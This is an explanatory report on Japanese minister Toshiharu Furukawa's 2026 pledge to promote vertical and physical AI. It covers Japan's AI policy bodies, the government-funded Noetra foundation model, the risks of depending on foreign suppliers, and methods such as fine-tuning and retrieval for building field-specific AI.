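# Digital minister Furukawa's pledge to promote narrow AI in Japan

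## What did Furukawa promise, and what does "narrow AI" mean?

Narrow AI is designed for one task or field, unlike large models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which handle many kinds of task. In October 2026 Toshiharu Furukawa, Japan's digital transformation minister, said the country would promote narrow AI to compete better with the United States and China. He meant vertical AI, which is for a specific field such as medicine or shipbuilding, and physical AI, which runs robots and other machines.

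Furukawa's pledge is a minister's statement, not a law, a budget or a cabinet decision, and on its own it commits Furukawa to little. It also follows an existing direction. In February 2026 the cabinet and the economy ministry held a first meeting on AI infrastructure, which MLex, in *Japan kicks off policy meeting for AI infrastructure investments* (2026), reported would focus on physical AI and vertical AI. The *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), published in May by the Liberal Democratic Party, the main ruling party, has a section on each. In July the English text of the government's second AI Basic Plan (Cabinet Office, 2026) put both under the heading "Japan's Winning Strategy". Only the pledge's umbrella word, "narrow", is unfamiliar.

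"Compete better" is also a fairly modest aim, and it fits what has since been reported of the government's ambitions. In late November, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) that Japan would revise its three main national security documents by the end of the year and declare in them the aim of becoming a leading AI nation after the United States and China. That seems to mean third place. The same outline calls for less reliance on other countries' AI, heavy investment in automated driving and physical AI, and a technological advantage that would make Japan indispensable to others. Japan could be indispensable while ranking third overall if it made a part that the first two countries need.

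### A surgeon and lawyer at the Digital Agency

Furukawa, 63, represents Saitama, the prefecture north of Tokyo, in the upper house of parliament. He worked as a surgeon and a lawyer before first winning his seat in 2007 and is now in his fourth term, according to *古川俊治デジタル相はどんな人か 自民・埼玉選挙区、医師と弁護士で生殖補助医療法を提出* (2026), a profile in the online newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞). The newspaper counted 2,149 statements by him in the parliamentary record, including 654 procedural remarks as a committee chairman. He has also worked on a law on assisted reproduction.

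So his expertise is in medicine and law, a reasonable background for thinking about vertical AI. Hospitals are far behind in adopting generative AI. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) reports figures from a government panel that put uptake at 8.9% in medicine, care and welfare, and 12.4% in logistics and transport.

His predecessor, Hisashi Matsumoto, was also a doctor. Matsumoto took office in October 2025 and told Jiji Press that the difficulty of using medical data had frustrated him many times in his career (*New Digital Minister Seeks National Debate on Medical Data Use*, 2025). He was still in the cabinet on 7 July 2026, when he co-chaired a meeting on digital reform. Furukawa almost certainly replaced Matsumoto when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi reshuffled the cabinet in September.

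The digital minister's job seems to have grown between Matsumoto and Furukawa. The attendance list in 内閣官房's *デジタル行財政改革会議（第14回） 議事録等* (2026), the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes of that July meeting, shows Matsumoto in charge of digital reform and Kimi Onoda in charge of AI strategy and science policy. By October the government was asking Furukawa to lead the review of the AI Act, the law on which the AI Basic Plan is based. Whatever his exact titles, Furukawa now handles a good part of AI policy.

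### Who decides AI policy in Japan

The AI Strategic Headquarters, headed by the prime minister, is the top body. Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026) that the government presented its interim draft on vertical AI there in July, with 19 fields for intensive support.

The Cabinet Office does much of the supporting work. It runs an expert panel on AI strategy led by Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo. 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回） 議事概要* (2026), a summary of the panel's sixth meeting in June, lists attendees from the start-up Sakana AI, Sony and the electronics company NEC, alongside academics and a lawyer. At its next meeting, on 26 October, the panel discussed working groups on revising the AI Act and on ways to measure progress.

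The economy ministry deals with industry and investment, as its part in the February meeting suggests. Furukawa's own organisation, the Digital Agency, mostly handles the government's computer systems. Its recent notices cover technical standards for local government systems, a rebuilt bidding system for public works and the upkeep of a website for visitors to Japan. This work is useful to a minister who wants public offices to adopt AI, but it has little to do with robot factories.

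On 20 October the cabinet also formally approved a body to coordinate the ministries, the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, which replaces a digital reform council dating from 2023. Jiji Press, in *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026), reported the decision to create it in July. Its two chairs are the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, who coordinates the ministries for the prime minister, and the minister for promoting AI and digital reform, evidently Furukawa, given the tasks he received. *政府、AI・デジタル改革推進会議を設置 デジタル行財政改革会議は廃止し検討引き継ぎ* (春夏冬, 2026) notes that only eight people fill the council's 13 ministerial seats, because several hold more than one post.

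Even this leaves some of the work to a separate Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, which is looking at rules that hold back AI and self-driving vehicles. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* gives May 2027 as the rough date for its recommendations. Nine experts spoke at the new council's first meeting. 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026), which draws on the minutes, reports a request for the government to clarify which body is in charge of regulation.

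### What Furukawa can order himself

The best guide to his actual powers is the list of jobs Kihara assigned at that first meeting, on 22 October, which the prime minister's office (首相官邸) published in *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026). Much of the list concerns "AI transformation", or AX, the government's term for redesigning work and public services around AI.

| Task | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
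| Describe what government, industry and daily life should look like in 2030 after AX | Furukawa | End of 2026 |
| Write principles for structural reform to suit AX | Furukawa | End of 2026 |
| Review the AI Act and related laws, and strengthen the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which works on evaluating AI systems | Furukawa | None set |
| Change rules so that AI and people can share work well | Furukawa and Nakatsuka, with other ministers | "Promptly" |
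| Recheck old rules that assume paper or physical presence | Furukawa and Nakatsuka, with Yamashita | None set |
| Plan AX in public and semi-public fields, starting with self-driving | Furukawa, with other ministers | In stages |
| Draw up a fast-acting plan to speed up the use of AI | Akazawa | End of 2026 |
| Work out measures to secure Japan's strengths in physical AI and robots | Akazawa, with Furukawa | None set |

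The last row matters most for the pledge. Physical AI is half of what Furukawa said Japan would promote, but Ryosei Akazawa, who became economy minister in October 2025, leads that work, and Furukawa's role is to cooperate.

Furukawa's own authority extends mostly to producing documents, namely a picture of 2030 and a set of principles. These could matter a good deal if other ministries follow them, but he cannot open a road to driverless buses by himself. Hiroshi Nakatsuka, the regulatory reform minister, has his own plans for self-driving vehicles. He told Jiji Press, in *New Japan Minister Seeks Early Spread of Self-Driving Tech* (2026), that he hoped to speed up deployment "by removing various restrictions and collecting data". Nakatsuka also belongs to a different party, the Japan Innovation Party, which is the Liberal Democrats' coalition partner. The finance ministry and parliament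 must approve any new money. Furukawa's pledge is therefore best understood as his account of a policy that several ministers have to carry out.

### The terms

Computer scientists have used "narrow AI" for decades as the opposite of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could do almost any mental work a person can. A common example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess.

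A **general-purpose model** can handle many kinds of tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The same GPT model can translate a contract, explain a blood test and write a computer program.

A **foundation model** is a model that learns from broad data and that other people then adapt to their own uses. One example is Llama, a family of language models that Meta publishes for others to download and modify. The term overlaps heavily with "general-purpose" model, and people often swap the two, but "general-purpose" describes what a model can do, while "foundation" means that others build on it, as a car maker's chassis may end up under an ambulance or a delivery van. A foundation model need not be a chatbot. Biologists have trained some only on protein sequences, for other laboratories to build on.

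**Vertical AI** is AI for one field. An example would be a system that helps chemists choose which molecules to test as possible drugs. Jiji Press defines it as "AI tailored for specific fields", and the Liberal Democratic Party also calls it "Domain-Specific AI".

**Physical AI** is AI "that moves robots and other devices in the real world", according to the English text of the first AI Basic Plan (Cabinet Office, 2026). A self-driving car, for example, uses camera images and other readings to work out what is around it, then steers.

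A machine can be both vertical and physical. For example, a robot that learns to weld ship hulls serves one industry and does physical work.

### Narrow in what it can do, or only in what it is for

Two systems can both count as narrow AI and have almost nothing in common inside.

AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure predictor that DeepMind unveiled in 2020, is narrow in capability. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. AlphaFold 2 takes the order of the amino acids as its input. It compares that order with those of related proteins in other species, looks for pairs of positions that tend to change together (a sign that they touch in the folded shape), and estimates each atom's position in space. A biologist cannot ask it to summarise a patient's chart, because it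 accepts amino acids and returns coordinates.

A hospital that wants a tool for its nurses might pay for access to a general-purpose model and write standing instructions telling it to draft handover notes in the hospital's format and decline other work. The hospital then connects the model to the ward's records. It might also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, in this case a few thousand good handover notes. The nurses see a program that does one job, but it is narrow only in use. The underlying model can still translate Portuguese and write software, and with different instructions and records it would be a tool for lawyers.

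The boundary between narrow and general AI is not perfectly sharp. Heavy fine-tuning can weaken a model's other skills, though it seldom removes them cleanly, and a small language model trained from scratch on one industry's documents would fall somewhere in between. Asking what the system could do without its instructions and interface still settles most cases. AlphaFold 2 could do exactly what it did before, while the nurses' tool could do nearly everything a general-purpose model can.

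Furukawa's term, vertical AI, covers both specialized models and adapted general-purpose ones, because it is defined by the field a system serves, regardless of how the system is built. In drug development, one of the 19 fields in the July draft, researchers can use AlphaFold-style predictors alongside adapted language models. Police operations, another of the fields, involve a lot of reading, writing and searching, so an adapted general-purpose model is the more obvious choice.

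Physical AI stretches the word "narrow" even further. An older industrial robot that repeats one weld on every car body is about as narrow as a machine can be. In *Japan's manufacturing sector and the race for physical AI*, the Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo think tank, contrasts traditional robots, which work in tightly controlled settings, with physical AI, which "aims for general-purpose operation" across many different ones. Its developers want a robot that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen or warehouse. Judged by capability, physical AI is an attempt to make robots less narrow. It belongs under Furukawa's heading because it runs machines, and Japan already makes a lot of them.

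This looseness matters in practice because the two kinds of tool have different requirements. To build something like AlphaFold, a country needs good data from one science and people who understand it. To build the nurses' tool, it also needs a general-purpose model, quite possibly one made in California. A Japanese company that trains a protein predictor from scratch and one that adds nursing instructions to an American model would both be promoting narrow AI in Furukawa's sense, but only the first would avoid relying on the general-purpose models in which the United States and China lead.

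## Why does Japan put specialised AI ahead of large general-purpose models?

Japanese officials believe that Japan cannot win a race to build the largest models, and that AI companies are starting to compete over something Japan is better at. Masaaki Taira, Matsumoto's predecessor as digital minister, said on 31 May 2026 that challenging the largest models head-on would lead to defeat. The belief that competition is shifting towards Japan's strengths needs more argument. It also fits poorly with the budget, because most of the government's regular AI spending this year is going on a large model of Japan's own.

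### From scale to integration

The most detailed version of the optimistic case is in 内閣府・経済産業省's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), slides that Cabinet Office and economy ministry officials prepared for a working group on AI and semiconductors on 12 February. Until now, developers have competed on scale by training ever larger models on as much web data as they could collect, which favours whoever has the most chips and money. The officials expect the next contest to be over "integration" (統合力), the ability to combine AI with a particular workplace's data and machines.

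A steelmaker, for example, has data that the developer of the world's best chatbot lacks, such as twenty years of temperature logs from one furnace and records of what an experienced operator does when the readings start to drift. The web has plenty of textbooks on steelmaking, but not these records. The steelmaker also owns the control equipment that would have to act on a model's recommendations.

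The officials think Japan has a lot of this kind of material, including data and know-how from factories, logistics, construction, medicine, elderly care and disaster response, control technology, and the capacity to make analogue and older-generation chips, which read sensors and drive motors. These strengths helped little in predicting web text, but they could be very valuable if AI moves into machines.

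Many companies also had problems in trials of general-purpose models, according to the officials' slides. The officials conclude that large productivity gains will require AI that can do or support a firm's core work.

The market forecasts in the same slides are weaker support. The officials put vertical AI at about 10.8 trillion yen in 2034 and 35 trillion in 2040. They put physical AI, excluding self-driving, at 12.5 trillion yen in 2035 and 55 trillion in 2040. Market research firms supplied the figures up to the mid-2030s. After that, the officials assumed that growth would continue at the same rate, 34.4% a year for physical AI, so the 2040 figures deserve little weight.

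The biggest problem with the argument is that new general-purpose models may later replace the specialised ones. The officials raise this themselves, though they write that specialised models are needed in the short term. They say the replacement could happen if general-purpose models became much better at each industry's work, or if their developers got hold of industry data and learned the work from it.

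The slides cite a December 2025 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as a sign that experts had moved their predictions of superhuman AI from about 2027 to the early 2030s. This offers some reassurance on timing, but it is weak support for an industrial strategy. General-purpose models improved very quickly in 2026, and a year-old forecast is little guide to how capable they will be when a specialised product started today reaches its customers. The forecast is also irrelevant to the data route, because an American developer doesn't need superhuman AI to sign a contract with a Japanese steelmaker.

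Workplace data should stay useful longer than any particular model, though. If a future version of Gemini can run a furnace, it will probably still need that furnace's logs to do it well, and the mill can charge for them. So data looks like a considerably safer bet than specialised models.

### From "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty"

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's white paper adds a political argument. Governments that talk about "sovereign AI" usually mean a general-purpose foundation model that their own country has built and owns. The party calls that goal "strategically insufficient" and proposes "AI sovereignty" instead. By this it means that Japan can control the AI it relies on, keep it running and negotiate over it, without depending too heavily on any one country or company. The term covers everything from chips and cloud services to data, models and daily operations.

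A ministry can have sovereign AI and still do worse on AI sovereignty than a ministry without it. Suppose one ministry uses a Japanese model but runs it on computers rented from an American cloud company. It has sovereign AI, but it would lose the service if the company cut it off. A second ministry uses an American model every day, but it stores its data in Japan and has tested a substitute that runs on its own servers. It owns no Japanese model, but it could keep working after a cut-off, so it does better on AI sovereignty.

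The party would divide AI by use. In defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research, it wants Japan to be able to replace a supplier or survive a disruption. Elsewhere, it wants Japan to use the best technology in the world, wherever that comes from. It calls the alternative "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism". In the February slides, officials similarly list a national habit of self-sufficiency among the reasons why Japan's share of the world semiconductor industry fell from 50% to under 10%, along with trade friction with the United States and the slump in Japan's own digital industry.

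The white paper also covers a less obvious kind of control, over an AI system's objective function, which is the quantity the system is designed to maximise or minimise. A hospital scheduling tool that maximises occupied beds will produce different schedules from one that minimises waiting times. If the hospital cannot see this difference, its supplier in effect chooses the aim. The party therefore wants these aims, and the tests that developers use to judge models, to be comparable across several models.

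This approach is more sensible than wanting a national chatbot for its own sake. But the party sets no limit for "excessive" dependence, so almost any mixture of Japanese and foreign technology could count as sovereign. A stricter test might measure how many days each essential service could run after its main foreign supplier left.

### How far behind Japan is

| Measure | Japan | United States | China |
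|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $0.93 billion | $109.08 billion | $9.29 billion |
| Use of generative AI, second half of 2025 | 19.1% (53rd in the world) | 28.3% (24th) | 16.3% (61st) |

Both rows come from the February slides. The Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry took the investment figures from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and the usage figures from Microsoft, which counted people using AI tools on Windows. American private investment was about 117 times Japan's, and China's was ten times Japan's. Japan came 14th of the 15 countries on the chart, behind Sweden, Israel and the Netherlands and just ahead of Italy.

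These figures are rough, and old for such a fast-moving industry. They count investment by where the recipient company is based, so the billions that SoftBank's parent group has put into OpenAI count as American. They also leave out much of what established companies spend on AI internally. Even so, no plausible correction would close the hundred-to-one gap.

A companion chart on government spending is less reliable. It shows spending of $329 billion in the United States, $133 billion in China and $10 billion in Japan between 2019 and 2023, based largely on statistics compiled by the software company AIPRM. The American figure is far too high for public spending on AI alone and probably includes private money.

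Japan also has far less computing capacity than the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. In Japan, SoftBank opened a platform in December 2025 with 1,224 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the main type of chip used to train AI. It plans to expand to more than 4,000, according to SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. Launches AI Computing Platform Powered by NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* (2025). That is a sizeable machine for research, but American developers are building single sites that draw a gigawatt of power or more, enough for several hundred thousand such chips.

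The strongest commercial AI models, Claude, GPT and Gemini, are all American, and the strongest freely downloadable ones are Chinese. No Japanese general-purpose model is close to either group in capability.

Officials also worry about Japan's "digital deficit", the amount by which its payments to foreigners for digital services exceed its earnings from selling such services abroad. The economy ministry expects the deficit to reach about 10 trillion yen by 2030 if it keeps growing as it did from 2022 to 2024. That would be close to the 10.9 trillion yen Japan spent on imported crude oil in 2024. Besides AI models, the deficit covers cloud computing, online advertising and licence fees for films and music, so even a very successful Japanese model would leave much of it in place.

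Taira's pessimism about the largest models looks well founded, but investment figures cannot show whether Japan would do better at integration. Competition that favours countries with factories and machines also suits China, where, as the Liberal Democratic Party notes, the state is concentrating investment in physical AI and robotics.

### The large model Japan is paying for

Japan is still funding large models. The draft budget for fiscal 2026, which runs to March 2027, set aside 502.7 billion yen for AI, of which 387.3 billion, or 77%, was for a single large foundation model. The total excludes programmes whose AI spending officials could not separate. Adding the 438 billion yen for AI in the previous year's supplementary budget lowers the model's share to about 41%. Either way, it is easily the largest item in a policy that Furukawa describes as promoting narrow AI.

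The economy ministry announced the aid on 30 June, saying it wanted to help Japan catch up with the United States and China, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. The recipient is Noetra, a company that SoftBank and others founded for the purpose. The government may pay up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years. The 387.3 billion yen is the first instalment, and the rest depends on progress, according to Chen's *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (2026).

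Noetra's core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, and it has 44 investors in all. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) lists most of them, including the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, Nippon Steel, the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron, and Japan's three largest banks. These investors could give Noetra data and customers from many industries, but they also include nearly everyone who might have judged the project from outside. Three of them, Sakana AI, Sony and NEC, had people at the government's expert panel in June, and a fourth, the Matsuo Institute, has close ties to the university laboratory of Yutaka Matsuo, who leads that panel.

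The whole project is called FRONTia. According to GENIAC (2026), the economy ministry's programme for supporting generative AI, Noetra develops the model, while AIST, a national research institute, leads a separate track of more exploratory research.

The large model is meant to be the base for specialised ones. The economy ministry (METI) set out this arrangement in April in its *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026). It starts with a multimodal foundation model, which can handle images, sound and other data as well as text. Developers add data from one industry to make a model for that field, and a company can then add its own records to make its own version. A shipbuilder, for example, might take a shipbuilding version of Noetra's model that other yards also use and train it further on its own welding records.

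So the government treats the large model as infrastructure and expects the products built on it to earn the money. On this view, the large model and narrow AI are parts of one plan. The plan will work only if Noetra's model is good enough that companies choose it over a free foreign one.

In the February slides, the first target is a model with the same basic performance as the open models that Japanese companies already commonly use. Developers would later add more kinds of data and deeper reasoning. Noetra plans a language and reasoning model in stages from fiscal 2026, and a model that also handles images, video and audio by fiscal 2028. By fiscal 2030 it plans to have what it calls "Real-world Native AI", which would understand space and the physical properties of objects.

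For now, Noetra will use computers that other companies run in Japan. Its own centre is to have about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) places the centre in Sakai, near Osaka. NVIDIA (2026) puts its capacity at 140 megawatts, and IDC (2026), a market research firm, reports that it will have at least 30 times the theoretical AI performance of ABCI 3.0, AIST's supercomputer. As the centre expands, Nvidia expects it to support the training of models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about twice as many as the largest model SoftBank has built.

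Construction of the centre begins in April 2027 and it should open in June 2028, only about ten months before the end of fiscal 2028, when the second model is due. Noetra will have to do much of its early work on far smaller machines or train the second model in a hurry. By the time the centre opens, the open models it set out to match in 2026 will be long out of date.

NEDO, the government agency that runs the project, states in *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業* that the models' trained weights will be released within Japan before the project ends. Weights are the final values of a model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run or modify the model without the developer's permission. This is an advantage for a Japanese factory, which could keep both the model and its production data on its own premises. Limiting the release to Japan could be difficult because weights are files, which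 are easy to copy. In its announcement, Nvidia refers to "open" models and doesn't mention a national limit.

Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, said at the launch event that he wanted to offer the world a "third option" besides the United States and China. That sounds ambitious, given that the full 1 trillion yen, spread over five years, is less than 6% of what private investors put into American AI in 2024 alone. The money ought to be enough for a solid base model with good Japanese and some knowledge of factories, which is all the layered plan strictly requires.

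### Other Japanese developers

Several companies were building models before Noetra existed, and most of them now have a stake in it.

SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language-model subsidiary, makes the Sarashina series. It built a model with about 460 billion parameters in fiscal 2024 and planned a commercial one with 70 billion, according to SoftBank (2025). It has since moved towards robots as well, and in September it won support from the GENIAC programme for a model to control two-armed robots on production lines (SB Intuitions, *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択*, 2026).

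Preferred Networks is unusual in making its own AI chips as well as models and finished products. Its president, Daisuke Okanohara, described this range, including a chip due in 2027, to the finance ministry's research institute in April 2026. The company has invested in Noetra and is contributing its experience with robots and foundation models, according to Preferred Networks (2026). If its chips were competitive, they would reduce Japan's need for Nvidia's, but Noetra's planned centre uses Nvidia chips.

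Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up valued at about 400 billion yen according to 東洋経済オンライン's *【Sakana AI CEOに直撃】 元Google研究者が語るグローバルAIの現在地* (2026), has so far mostly built on other developers' models. On 25 November it announced Namazu Small, a 30-billion-parameter model. Sakana started from Nemotron 3 Nano, which Nvidia had already trained on general data and published, and did all the further training itself. Namazu Small had a higher average score across a set of tests than an Nvidia model four times its size, according to 日本時事新聞's *サカナAI、300億パラメータの「Namazu Small」 4倍規模のNVIDIAモデルも試験平均で上回る* (2026).

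Sakana now wants to do the first stage too, by training a model from scratch in its Sawara project, which gives the company control over the data and methods. EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026) reported that a smaller version, meant to run on customers' own computers, is due in 2027 and a larger one will follow.

The government can point to some earlier successes from GENIAC, which helped one developer train a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch that beat GPT-4o in Japanese, and helped another build, for under 100 million yen, two smaller models that beat GPT-4. These results show that Japanese engineers can train competent models cheaply, but not that Japan is catching up, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024.

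### What happens if a foreign supplier withdraws

A country that sells vertical AI built on foreign models may still depend on foreign companies. The Japanese company deals with the customer, but the American company that supplies the model sets its price and can change or withdraw it. NEDO makes a version of this objection in its summary of the Noetra project, where it says that Japan's specialised models currently rest on foreign ones and links this to the growing digital deficit. In a separate specification for a survey of the technology, NEDO adds that Japan will increasingly need a domestic model that protects workplace data and that companies can rely on in future.

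On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them only on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare. The order made the case for funding Noetra much easier to explain, though it did not prompt the funding, which was already in Japan's draft budget by February.

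Japanese users almost certainly lost access to the two models for those 19 days, since export controls restrict what people abroad can obtain and Anthropic had withdrawn the models. It is unclear how much this hurt anyone in Japan. The order covered only Anthropic's two most advanced models, so most users could presumably have switched to an older Claude model or a competitor's.

A switch like that is easy for someone drafting emails but harder for a specialised product. The hospital with the handover-notes tool could reuse its instructions and records with another model, but not its fine-tuning, which exists only in the weights of the model it had been renting. It would have to fine-tune the new model and then check that the notes were still safe to use, which could easily take longer than 19 days.

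Sakana's position is better. It has its own copy of Nemotron, which Washington cannot delete, so it could keep selling Namazu Small through any export ban. It might lose access to Nvidia's next model, and Namazu would then slowly fall behind. Chinese open models carry a similar risk from Beijing, but a company that uses open models from both countries is fairly well protected against either government.

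Noetra doesn't use foreign models but still depends on foreign chips, and IDC titled its account of the project "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence". Working from a Morgan Stanley estimate, the technology news site Tom's Hardware puts the price of the 27,500 GPUs at roughly $1.5 billion, before memory, networking or cooling. That is about a quarter of the government's maximum contribution, and it would go to a Californian company. The chips are also subject to American export law, and most of them won't be in Japan for some time. Until they are installed, the US government could stop Japan's domestic model as readily as it stopped Anthropic's. The risk falls after that, because a GPU keeps working after a ban and a rented model does not.

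A domestic model probably wouldn't have helped many people in June either. Noetra's first model is meant to match ordinary open models, so a company that had lost access to Anthropic's best models would probably have tried GPT or Gemini first. A Japanese model would matter if every American supplier cut off service at once. That is unlikely between allies, but the June order showed that customers in allied countries can still lose service. A mediocre model that is certain to be available may be worth paying for in hospitals, power grids and the armed forces, though probably not in an advertising agency.

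### Whether Japan can bargain its way out

The Liberal Democratic Party argues that Japan should not only guard against cut-offs but also gain leverage, by becoming so necessary to the world's AI industry that nobody would want to cut it off. It names chip-making equipment, wafers, materials, communications and industrial data as strengths to build on. Business leaders have made the same case for the wider economy. In *Japan's Path to Enduring Relevance* (2026), Masahiro Kihara, who runs the bank Mizuho and is a vice chair of the business federation Keidanren, argues that Japan should make itself indispensable in an age of power politics.

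Japan is strong in the materials and machines used to make chips. An Nvidia GPU starts as a disc of very pure silicon, and Japanese companies make a large share of the world's supply of these discs. Before printing the circuit, the chip factory coats the disc with a light-sensitive chemical, often Japanese, in a machine that often comes from Tokyo Electron. If Japan stopped exporting these materials and machines, production of advanced chips, including those that run Claude and GPT, would slow down everywhere.

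Using this power would be difficult. A Japanese embargo would first hurt chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which have no influence over American export policy. Japan's own exporters would lose sales, and Noetra's chip supply would suffer along with everyone else's. Customers also develop other sources, as Korean companies did after Japan tightened controls on three chip-making materials bound for South Korea in 2019. This leverage works best as a reason for Washington to consult Tokyo before it acts, and would not help a hospital whose software had already stopped working.

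This argument also doesn't fully support the pledge, because Japan's bargaining power comes from wafers, chemicals and machines, and doesn't depend on vertical AI. Promoting narrow AI adds to that power only if Japanese companies make something that foreigners cannot easily replace, such as a model for running chemical plants that American manufacturers come to rely on. The officials behind the February slides hope for this, and want Japanese models for manufacturing, disaster response and elderly care to win a large share of the world market. A vertical product that serves only Japanese customers and runs on an American model would leave Japan with less bargaining power than before.

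## How is vertical AI built, and does it beat general-purpose models?

Vertical AI beats general-purpose models at some jobs, mostly ones that depend on data the general models weren't trained on, such as one hospital's patient records. On questions that textbooks and journals can answer, the best general-purpose models now match or outperform most specialised ones. A small specialised model can still be the better choice for those questions if the model has to be cheap or run on the customer's own computers.

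Developers have five main ways to make an AI product for one field, and they often combine them.

| Method | What the developer needs | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Enough data to teach the model everything it will know | Every parameter, starting from random values |
| Continued pretraining | A large body of text or images from the field | Most or all parameters, usually by a little |
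| Fine-tuning | Examples of inputs with the right outputs | Some or all parameters, or a small added set |
| Retrieval | Well-organised, up-to-date documents | Nothing; the model receives relevant passages with each question |
| Connection to software | Access to the field's programs and records | Nothing; the model gains tools it can use |

### Methods that change the model

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random parameters, runs an example through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. After millions of repetitions, the model can do the task.

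If the task is well defined, the model and its data can both be small. An April 2025 presentation by Matsuo's laboratory lists projects with Japanese companies, including one that looks for hairs and dirt in packaging film and another that gives early warning of faults in a chemical plant. The film-inspection model needs photographs labeled clean or dirty, but no training in Japanese.

A language model needs far more data. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Lang1, a family of models trained from scratch at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group. The researchers used 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the hospitals' records and added 627 billion from the internet, presumably because patient notes alone would not teach a model ordinary English.

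Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token. In continued pretraining, a developer takes a finished model and trains it further in the same way on text from one field. The text needs no labels, so a shipbuilder could use old manuals and inspection reports as they are. The model learns the field's vocabulary and facts but can lose some of what it learned before, so developers usually mix in general data to limit this.

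Google made its medical model MedGemma in this way from Gemma 3, a general-purpose model that anyone can download. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026), Google first retrained the part of Gemma that processes images, using millions of medical images with text. It kept medical data to 2% of the training data to protect the model's general abilities. It then trained the language part to work with the new image part, raising the medical share to about 12%.

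The developers added no medical text in that second stage because Gemma's original training data was already broad. For a text-only version of MedGemma, they skipped continued pretraining because early experiments had given better results without it. This suggests that published medical text may be a poor basis for a vertical product, since general-purpose models have often already learned from it.

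Fine-tuning trains a model further on worked examples. For the handover-notes tool, each example would pair a ward record with a good note. A version called LoRA needs less computing power because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small added set, which makes it practical to adapt very large models.

After pretraining on those hospital notes, Lang1 was still close to chance at predicting events such as a patient's return to hospital within 30 days. It learned to predict them only when the researchers fine-tuned it on discharge notes labelled with what had happened next. Pretraining also helped, because a model that skipped it did 4.7 percentage points worse even with all 362,259 labelled examples.

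Fine-tuned models need upkeep too. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) points out that a hospital may have to repeat the fine-tuning when its staff change how they write notes.

### Methods that leave the model alone

When a user asks a question, retrieval software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages. A hospital can therefore correct a rule by editing one file, without retraining the model.

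*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) reports how much document search helped a general-purpose model at Hokkaido University Hospital. The hospital runs the model, China's Kimi K2.6, on its own server. The test had 180 questions in Japanese about fee schedules, treatment guidelines and the hospital's own manuals. The model answered 10.7% correctly without documents, and 81.3% when the software ran one search and gave it the top ten passages.

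The score reached 97.2% when the model could search repeatedly, open documents and run code on them. Most of this further gain came from questions that involved filtering or counting, such as finding every payment category in which a certain period lasts at least 30 days, because ten passages rarely contain the whole list. The development team wrote the questions and organised the documents to suit the system, so other hospitals should expect lower scores, but the gap between 10.7% and 97.2% is far too big for those choices to explain. The model was not trained on the hospital's rules.

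Retrieval doesn't remove errors. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested legal research tools that the publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had built around their own collections of law. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without those collections. A tool can still find the wrong case or misinterpret the right one.

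A developer can also connect a model to a field's software so that the model can fill in a form, query a database or start a calculation. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes Doctorina, a medical product built largely in this way. Its language models are all general-purpose. OpenAI's o3 takes the doctor's role, versions of GPT-5 handle translation, attachments and final recommendations, and a smaller model handles references. A routing program passes work between them.

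### What the extra training costs

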